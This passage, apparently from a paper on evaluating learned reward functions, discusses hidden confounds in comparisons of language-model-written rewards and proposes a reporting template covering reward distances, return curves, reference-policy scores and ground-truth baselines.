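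One method in a comparison can also get extra help unnoticed. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the success rate was 31.2% when a language model wrote a reward in one attempt and 86.7% when it could revise its reward after short training runs, but the revising model had also received advice about common mistakes. When they gave both versions the same description and advice, across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Comparisons of learned rewards need the same care with tuning, early stopping and the number of attempts.

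### A reporting template

A paper that compares learned rewards on a benchmark could report these measurements:

| Measurement | Details to include | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the learned and ground-truth rewards | The distance used, the coverage distribution, the share of transitions missing from the sample, and the measured distance of a reshaped ground-truth reward, which should be zero | Disagreement that doesn't depend on training, and how much of the measured distance is estimation error |
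| Return curves | Ground-truth and learned returns for every seed, with at least two algorithms and some runs well past the main budget | Unfinished training, crossings, and ground-truth returns that fall while learned returns rise |
| Learned-reward scores of reference policies | Scores for a random policy, a good policy and the trained policy, with the same start states and discount factor, and any bonus or penalty used in training | Whether training missed better behaviour or the reward misranks the policies |
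| Training on the ground-truth reward | The same algorithm, budget, tuning effort, starting policy and shaping help as for the learned rewards | How hard the task is to learn even with the correct reward |

Kharyal and colleagues already report much of this, including learning curves, alignment scores and results for the ground-truth reward. They also plot learned returns against ground-truth returns during a single run, which shows some of the misrankings that cross-scoring is meant to detect. But the alignment scores and plots don't cover the frozen rewards in their retraining experiments. They could add cross-scoring to those experiments without any new training, by running the agents they had already trained on the ground-truth reward and summing the frozen reward those agents receive.
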